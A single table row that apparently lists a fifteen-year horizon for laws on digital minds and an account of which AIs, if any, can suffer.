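| Fifteen years | Laws on digital minds | A basic account of which AIs, if any, can suffer |
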